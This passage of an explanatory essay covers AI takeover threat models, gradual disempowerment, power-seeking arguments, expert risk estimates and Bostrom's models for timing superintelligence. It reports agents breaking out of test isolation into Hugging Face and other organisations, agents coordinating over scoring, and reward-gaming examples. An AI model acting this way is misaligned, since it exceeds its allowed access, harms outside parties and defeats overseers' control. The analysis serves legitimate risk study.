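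Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. An AI that cared about people even that much would have enough reason to let them live. Christiano thinks nobody can be confident that an AI wouldn't care that much.

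Yudkowsky answers that an AI building a Dyson swarm would still need a motive to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, even though it would lose almost no energy by doing so. The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $100 billion fortune is $45, and billionaires don't send $45 to everyone who would like it. A reader repeats this argument in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay. Christiano accepts that the AI would need a motive and claims only that a very weak one would be enough.

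Soares thinks that making an AI care about people in the right way, even slightly, is nearly as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. People who love nature might still redesign it so that animals stop suffering. An AI that is fond of something about humans might likewise replace them with a version it prefers.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates the probabilities in this dispute in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over, he gives an 85 percent chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because several AIs were racing one another. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive saves most people.

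Greenblatt gives a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, after allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth. He adds 4 percent for AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered and about 5 percent for extinction during the takeover itself, for a total of about 25 percent. If people don't go extinct, he expects about 35 percent of them to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

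He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his result depends heavily on the first guess. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At that figure, such concern would save people only about one time in ten.

Christiano and Greenblatt both think a weaker AI could be more dangerous to people than an overwhelmingly powerful one, because it might have to kill them to win or to stop them from fighting back. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction is a war between AIs, in which a side that slowed down by a few days to protect people could lose everything.

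People who survived might live for a very long time. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could run their share of the world as well as physics allows, which would include defeating aging. But their share of matter and energy would eventually run out, and none of them could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge.

A misaligned AI might make uploading compulsory. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive only as uploads could take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, while keeping their bodies alive might take up to a billionth. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore scan everyone and use the Earth for something else. Greenblatt counts this as death unless the person agrees to it, or would agree after thinking it over. If uploads have no experiences, the AI would have killed everyone, even though it meant to keep them alive.

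The AI would also take nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. If it left the survivors a trillionth of the stars in those galaxies, they would have about 400 million, enough for anyone who only wants a long and comfortable life. But humanity would have permanently lost almost all of its potential, so this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The survivors would also depend on the AI's goodwill for the rest of their lives.

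### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future without any AI rebelling. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI filled all these roles better and more cheaply, companies and governments could manage without people and would have less reason to look after them.

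People could begin to lose control when a company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors already have. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less to fear from a strike. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying, while AI-written news and entertainment could change what voters want. MIRI adds that the more an economy relies on AI, the more it costs to shut the AI down.

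Medicine for aging might arrive on schedule in such a world, but people would have to keep receiving it for centuries, and few would have wages to pay for it. If each patient had a 1 percent chance each year of a company or government permanently cutting off their treatment, half would lose it within 69 years. In a population that didn't age, this would be a far greater danger than accidents and infections, which kill 0.07 percent of people a year in the simple model used earlier.

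Uploads would be even more exposed, because an upload needs a working computer at every moment, and somebody else might own that computer. In space, competing companies would keep building factories and probes. People might own stock in these companies at first, but their share of the total could shrink until it gave them no influence.

Slow change gives people time to notice the problem. They would still have votes and property, and could ask AI for advice on how to keep them. Retired people in rich countries do no paid work, yet governments pay their pensions, partly because they vote. That is good evidence that political rights can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But those rights depend on judges, police and officials, and AI could replace them too. A country that kept people in charge might also fall behind one that didn't. No economy has ever run without human workers,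 so nobody knows how long such rights would last in one.

### When a few people control an AI that obeys them

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Better alignment could make a human takeover more dangerous, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners would obey them while they seized power. Dictators have always needed help from other people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials who can resign or leak documents. A dictator whose army and civil service were made up of obedient AIs would not face that resistance.

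Old age limits how long a dictator can rule. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died in old age, and their successors abandoned some of their policies. A treatment for aging would remove this limit, so it could help make a tyranny permanent. Uploading could help too, because a ruler could store back-up copies of himself in case of assassination and fill the government with other copies, who would at least begin with the same aims.

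Such a ruler might give everyone the treatment, since it would cost him almost nothing, or he might give it only to people who obeyed him. Losing it would be a terrible punishment for someone who otherwise expected to live for a thousand years. If he also had an early lead in the solar system and his software ran the first probes, his rule could spread to other stars.

It is hard to say whether rule by a human would be better than rule by a misaligned AI. A human ruler would probably want some conscious beings to exist and be happy. But he might also hate his enemies, and he could torture uploaded prisoners for longer than any body could survive, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

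Precautions against one of these dangers can increase another. MIRI wants a worldwide halt on progress towards superintelligence, with the remaining advanced work confined to a few monitored and secured sites. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that democratic countries spread data centres and chip production among themselves, and that many groups keep access to the best AI. Concentrating the work in a few sites makes it easier to inspect but also easier for a small group to seize. Several countries could run those sites jointly, but they would have to agree to this before any of them had a decisive lead.

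### Whether AI successors would be a failure

Some people would welcome AI inheriting the galaxy. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children and expected them to outgrow and replace us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), asks whether it would be so bad even if AIs took over and killed everyone, in a passage quoted in another of the book's supplements, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Humans replaced earlier species, he says, and it is arrogant to think that our form should last for ever. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life.

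Transhumanists can't easily dismiss the idea that AI could be a worthy successor to humanity, because they already hope that posthumans will replace people as they are now. If it is good to become a much wiser being, it might also be good to create one. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the welfare of non-human minds matters, and they think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they argue that any superintelligence that companies built today would probably be nothing like the AI descendants Moravec hoped for.

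A misaligned superintelligence might not be conscious, or might not care whether anything else was. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and an even lower chance that it would care about happy experiences.

They also think human values are fragile, meaning that a future missing just one important value can lose nearly all its worth. An AI that valued pleasure but not variety might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all having the same experience forever. Yudkowsky has compared this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. So even a person who welcomes strange minds has good reason not to give everything to the first one, because it might prevent any others, including aliens,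 from existing.

Sutton's comparison with earlier species shows that replacement happens, but not that it is good. The argument from fragility shows that intelligence alone doesn't make a worthy successor, though it doesn't rule out a worthy non-human one. The argument is also weaker if many AIs with mixed, partly human motives share the future than if one AI maximizes a single aim.

Even excellent AI successors wouldn't make it acceptable to kill the people already here. Parents can hope their children will outlive and surpass them without accepting that their children may kill them. People could also hand over control later, once they understood what they were creating, but they might never get it back if they handed it over too soon.

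### What the arguments about power prove

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the claim that AIs with many different goals would all seek power. Thorstad separates three versions of it: that power would help an AI achieve many goals, that AIs are likely to seek some power, and that they are likely to seek so much that people permanently lose control. Only the third implies catastrophe, and he argues that the leading arguments don't establish it. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

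Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an AI that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He points out that these were simple systems and that an AI trained on most of human writing understands instructions far better. When he told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why.

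Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove in 2021 that most goals give an AI reason to seek power. They defined the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward the agent gets in its present state, *V*\*(*s*) is the most it can get from then on, including that reward, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much it values later rewards. E is the average over the goals it might have. They proved that for most ways of shuffling rewards among the states, an agent has at least as much power where it has more options.

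Suppose an AI agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in any of nine others. If each of the ten states gets a different reward at random, shutting down is best only one time in ten, so the agent usually does better by staying on.

Thorstad replies that engineers could replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. If that network had enough states, the same theorem would imply that most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. A defender could say that a clever AI would see that all those states are much the same. But then nobody could predict what the AI will do from the number of states, and the original argument relied on that number.

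He also objects that nobody gets their values by shuffling. A well-brought-up person is unlikely to harm an old woman crossing the road, even though there are far more ways to harm her than to help her. AI developers likewise choose what to train for. This is reassuring only if training works well, which MIRI doubts. Thorstad shows that the theorem doesn't settle the matter, but he doesn't claim to have shown that advanced AI would be safe.

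### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, and took about a week after the attack to work out that they were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents had exchanged messages and worked together. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

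Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that models from another leading company had also broken into real organisations during tests with faulty settings.

These incidents weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. GPT-4o's refusal shows only how a model responds when asked about an outrageous plan. The far more capable agents of 2026 could presumably have explained why breaking into a stranger's computers is wrong, yet they did it while pursuing a task. MIRI predicts this kind of behaviour, in which an AI gains access and information because they help with a goal. The incidents also show that developers can fail to contain their agents and can be slow to notice the failure.

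These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI would try to rule the world. The agents were taking hacking tests, so they already had a reason to attack computers, and human mistakes made it easier for them to reach real ones. Nobody has shown that they had a lasting aim beyond their task or wanted power over people. A future AI might go much further, but these agents did not come close to causing the permanent disempowerment that Thorstad asks his opponents to establish.

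### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk range from less than 1 percent to more than 90 percent. MIRI gives its own estimate and quotes those of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, and Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) for their estimates.

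| Who | What they estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively and soon | Over 90% |
| Leike, 2023 | Extinction-level catastrophe | 10% to 90% |
| Hinton, 2024 | "The existential threat" | Over 50% |
| Hinton, on another occasion | Extinction within 20 years | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
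| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

MIRI chose its quotations to support its case, so the two surveys are better guides to what experts in general believed. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and their respondents had no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed in 2021 how someone might arrive at such a number. He estimated the chance of each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The first two were that by 2070 people would be able to build powerful AI agents (65 percent) and would have strong incentives to do so (80 percent). The third was that aligned agents would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive to use (40 percent). The last three were that some misaligned agents would seek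 power in very damaging ways (65 percent), that this would grow until humanity had lost control (40 percent), and that losing control would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Small disagreements about each step make a large difference to the overall probability. Someone who put all six steps at 90 percent would get 53 percent. MIRI would also object to treating catastrophe as one chain that breaks if any step fails. It thinks many paths lead to disaster, so blocking one would help very little.

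The estimates also measure different losses. If Greenblatt is right, a 10 percent chance of AI takeover means about a 5 percent chance that any particular person dies in it, a 2.5 percent chance that everyone does, and a 10 percent chance that people lose nearly all of the reachable galaxies.

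## How long to delay advanced AI when aging kills in the meantime

About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could stop aging, postponing it would mean that some people die whom it could have saved, but building it too soon could kill everyone.

How long to wait depends on how dangerous the AI is, how quickly researchers can make it safer, and whose lives count. The impersonal view judges a choice by all the lives that would result, including those of people who exist only because of it. The person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. Nick Bostrom has written a paper from each point of view, and their conclusions about how long to delay are very different.

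### Why safety matters more than speed if future lives count

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses for each second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the loss would be about 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) lives per second. If the settlers were uploads, it would be about 10<sup>29</sup>, provided that uploads are conscious.

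Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Settled galaxies could support life for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1 percent of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's figures for the galaxies that slip out of reach would justify waiting even longer, about fifty million years, for a 1 percent better chance of success.

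Thorstad objects, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), that such reasoning only works if humanity becomes very safe afterwards. Suppose the chance of extinction is *q* in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive for

(1 − *q*)/*q*

more centuries. If *q* is 20 percent, that is four. Removing all the danger from the present century, but not from later ones, raises the expected number to 1/*q*, or five. The gain is exactly one century, whatever *q* is. Later centuries could have many more people, which would make the gain larger, but a civilization that dies out after a few centuries never reaches most of the stars. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about one in 14 million per century.

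The usual reply is that the danger could fall permanently. No single war or epidemic could reach settlements many light-years apart, and an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other threats. Distance would give less protection against a misaligned AI, which could send its own probes. Still, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will become almost perfectly safe makes the expected number of future lives about a thousandth of Bostrom's estimate, which is still enormous. This won't convince someone who refuses to let small chances of huge numbers decide what they do.

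Thorstad's objection also affects how long to wait. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 percent per century, a delay of four and a half years would reduce the expected future after expansion begins by about 1 percent. A 1 percent better chance of success would then justify waiting years, but not millions of years.

### When launching AI would lengthen the lives of people alive today

In 2003 Bostrom thought that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out in detail what that view implies for AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

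His first calculation allows only two choices, which are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97 percent.

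This result depends heavily on AI defeating aging. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. When an AI has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, launching it now is as good as never launching, but waiting for a safer AI could be better than either, so Bostrom does not conclude that people should launch at that risk.

### How long to wait while AI gets safer

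Bostrom therefore adds time to the model. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. After *t* years it is *p*<sub>0</sub> · *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). People die at a rate of *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 per year before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Their expected remaining life is

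*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> · (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Expected life is longest when the delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

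If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose safety improves by 10 percent a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 5 percent, people should launch immediately. With 20 percent they should wait about eight months, and with 80 percent about 14 years.

The formula also gives a rule to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), which is about 19 percent in this example. If the risk is 20 percent, another year's work would reduce it to 18 percent and raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative improvement of one fortieth. But in the model, one person in forty dies during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out.

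| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

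The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. When progress is very slow, it is often better to launch early because waiting reduces the risk so little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because researchers soon finish most of the safety work.

### Why a realistic death rate favours waiting longer

Assuming a constant death rate of one in forty a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Among 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 62 million, or 0.76 percent. People have 40 years left on average, but the risk of dying rises with age, so most of their deaths are decades away.

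With a death rate of 0.76 percent and safety improving by 10 percent a year, the risk at which people should launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay rises from eight months to about nine years, even allowing for the death rate to climb to about 1 percent as today's population ages. An AI with a starting risk of 5 percent would still be worth launching at once.

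The best delay also depends heavily on a person's age. In the simple model of aging used earlier, with the same 20 percent starting risk, the best delay is about 24 years for a 20-year-old, 19 years for a 30-year-old, nearly 10 for a 50-year-old and about 3 for a 65-year-old. For an 80-year-old, an immediate launch is best.

Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or living miserable lives have reason to want AI sooner, and he adds that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore hurry more. But the median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so most people would personally gain from a long delay if it were used well for safety research.

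### What discounting and risk aversion change

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about a year soon. If they discount each future year by 3 percent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years now, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk of launching now rather than never then drops from 97 to 44 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays under several assumptions. All the figures below have safety improving by 10 percent a year and keep Bostrom's constant death rate:

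| Assumptions | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after AI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters far more when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

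The last row allows for extra years being worth less to people who already have many. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them on the spot. In the basic model, taking that bet is as good as refusing it. With Bostrom's middle estimate of risk aversion, a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as good, so people would refuse. He took his estimates from studies in which people chose between lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how well those estimates apply to lives of a thousand years.

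### Whether to pause before or after AGI exists

So far the model assumes that people could launch AGI whenever they liked and that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom thinks research would speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system under controlled conditions and even use it to help. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would later slow.

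In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for almost four months, then by 25 percent over the following year, and slowly after that. The first 16 months would remove nearly half the risk left when AGI arrives. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and a little over two years if it is 80 percent.

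If people in this scenario could also choose when to build AGI, and the risk today were 20 percent, they would do best to follow the approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," building AGI at once and then pausing for 16 months.

This advice is sound only if most of the danger comes after deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before their public release. If AGI could escape from its developers in the same way, rushing to build it would bring the danger forward, and the planned pause might come too late. The advice also depends on a burst of safety progress once researchers have an AGI to study, which nobody has been able to observe yet.

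Testing could make the length of the pause depend on evidence. In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous their AGI is, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, good results let people launch two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when the results are bad.

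### How much risk extra wealth would justify

Economists have studied a similar choice in which AI offers wealth instead of long life. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop it. In one thought experiment, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often describe the benefit of consuming an amount *C* as

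*u*(*C*) = (*C*<sup>1−*θ*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *θ*),

where *θ* measures risk aversion. As *θ* approaches 1, this becomes the logarithm of *C*, so every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Jones finds that people with this attitude might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *θ* is 2, the benefit can never exceed 1, and someone who consumes 50 times what they need to survive already has 0.98. They have almost nothing to gain from more wealth and a whole life to lose, so Jones finds that they would accept a risk of about 2 percent at most.

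Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the prize much larger. They suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and discount the future by 3 percent a year. The middle column gives their results:

| Risk aversion (*θ*) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction | The same, if people now consume 50 times what they need to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
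| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

The published figures are so low at higher risk aversion partly because people in the model start out so rich. The figures imply present consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum, which looks more like an income in dollars than a realistic multiple. The last column repeats the calculation with a multiple of 50. People then accept much more risk, but the pattern Jones found remains.

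Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They also warn that a few political leaders or company heads may decide for everyone, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks.

Jones's results are cautious, but Bostrom notes that Jones also finds people would accept much more risk if AI lowered death rates. More possessions add little to a rich person's life, while another healthy decade could add a great deal. Much of the gap between Bostrom's high thresholds and the low ones here comes from the large gain he assumes, a life 35 times as long.

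Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he announced that an error in his code had affected the results on how long to pause, and that the corrected code favoured pausing in some cases. Results in this field can depend on small modelling details as well as on assumptions about the future.

### Whether people have agreed to the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent. A patient chooses surgery for herself, but whoever launches superintelligence also chooses for everyone else. Häggström accepts that waiting for every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

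A pause also affects people who never agreed to it, including a dying woman whom AI might have saved. But the two choices aren't equal, because most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them, and a majority vote would at least give the dying woman a say. The calculation by age suggests that if the world's people voted selfishly, most would choose a delay of a decade or more if the risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year.

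Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. He thinks overruling them on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests would be very dangerous paternalism.

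Bostrom has some evidence that people near death value staying alive more than others suppose. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who might have to make decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued that time. This supports treating old people's lives as valuable, but it doesn't show that the patients or anyone else would accept a large risk of human extinction to live longer.

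Judging choices by total years of life can also justify things that almost everyone would condemn. Suppose a machine could give 3 percent of people 1,400 more years each, but only by killing the other 97 percent. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person, which is more than the 40 they have now. Bostrom allows the risk in his model to be read as the expected share of people killed, so by the simple calculation, using this machine would be better than doing nothing.

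Equal odds don't distinguish the gamble with AI from the machine that sacrifices some people for others, because the machine could pick its victims by lottery. Total years of life therefore can't be the only thing that matters. A person's right not to be killed and their consent matter too. Bostrom's version with discounting would lower the share that the machine could kill to 44 percent, but few people would think that acceptable either.

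### What people owe to their families and descendants

Bostrom considers whether people might prefer to wait for the sake of those they love. A grandmother might accept her own death to give her grandchildren a safer future. But her grandchildren might accept more danger to save her, so Bostrom thinks these feelings roughly cancel out.

They cancel out only among people who are alive now. Häggström says he also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out. Someone who wants their family to continue for centuries has a strong reason to avoid extinction, and their love for relatives who have died does not offset it.

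How much this matters depends on how strong the feeling is. Suppose a man values humanity's survival after his own death as much as *V* extra years of his own life, and that humanity would be safe without AI. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest risk he should accept becomes

1 − (40 + *V*)/(1,400 + *V*).

He should still accept up to 94 percent if *V* is 40, but no more than about 49 percent if *V* is 1,400. Ordinary concern for descendants therefore only slightly changes the basic result, but someone who cares as much about future generations as about their own very long life should be far more cautious.

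### Whether medicine could remove the need to hurry

The case for haste would be much weaker if doctors could treat aging without superintelligence. If the annual risk of death before the launch fell to 1 in 1,400, waiting would lead to no more deaths than launching. In the basic model, people should then keep waiting while safety research makes any progress.

Bostrom accepts this point. He imagines people becoming confident that they can slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then choose to launch AGI in 50 years, because waiting that long would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. They could make this choice before the treatment existed, since knowing it was coming would make waiting safer.

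*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers the case where this medicine arrives at the same time as AGI. If AGI already exists and the risk starts at 80 percent, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 18 with a discount rate of 3 percent, and to nearly 34 with a rate of 1.5 percent. If life after AI would be much better in other ways, people would still have a reason to launch it eventually.

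Bostrom doubts that medicine will improve this quickly before AGI, because new treatments need long clinical trials. Those trials would also delay treatments that a superintelligence discovered, but his model assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Governments could reduce the conflict between safety and survival by paying for trials of aging treatments now. Even a moderately effective drug would keep some people alive longer while researchers made AI safer.

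### Why Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy

Bostrom says his results don't on their own support any particular policy. He leaves out the impersonal view, and nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. An attempt to pause could also make things worse. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or exempt the military and push AI research into secret weapons programmes. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

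He prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead over competitors to pause and take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when someone catches up. But the lead may be only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but the work might move abroad. An international agreement could prevent that if inspectors could enforce it, though it would be harder to end.

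Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom publish an argument for racing ahead while denying that he recommends it. He also fears that politicians or AI executives will take the calculations literally. Bostrom states the limits of his analysis clearly, and his models often favour waiting, but a reader who remembers only the 97 percent figure would badly misunderstand the models.

### What an extra year or two would cost

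Häggström worried in particular that the paper would encourage Amodei to race ahead. But in September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to slow down. He argued that this could give researchers another year or two to align, understand and test AI, as Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves.

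Of the 62 million people who die in a year, a one-year delay in advanced AI would lose only those whom AI would have saved. If AI would have saved them all, the delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many people as it lost. If AI would have saved two thirds of them, a reduction of half a percentage point would be enough. A two-year delay would require twice the reduction.

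If an AI takeover killed only half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would have to lower the chance of a takeover by about 1.5 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year, the delay would lower a 10 percent risk by 1 point, which is too little, and a 20 percent risk by 2 points, which is enough. For someone who also counts future generations, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay.

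Slowing AI development wouldn't have to stop medical research. Scientists could keep using existing AI to design drugs while companies stopped training more powerful models. The only lives lost to the delay would then be the additional ones that the more powerful models could have saved.

How much a delay would reduce the risk from AI is much harder to estimate. Gan models the period from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. In one plan, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original speed, finishing no more than a year late. Gan calculates that this could cut the risk to 8 percent. But his numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and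 nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

The length of a pause also depends on rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A one-year slowdown might therefore be possible without an agreement, but a two-year slowdown could give the lead to a less careful developer.

Companies could start with a short slowdown and use the outside evaluators to check whether it was working. Suppose that after a year, the risk of everyone dying had fallen only from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. Someone who counted only people alive today would then have little reason to support another year of delay, though counting future generations would still give them good reason to wait.

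## Whether a life without aging is good for people and for society

Every calculation about how long to delay AI treats extra years of healthy life as worth having. Some philosophers doubt that hundreds of extra years would be. Other critics accept that long lives would be good for the people who had them but expect them to harm society.

### The dragon that eats old people

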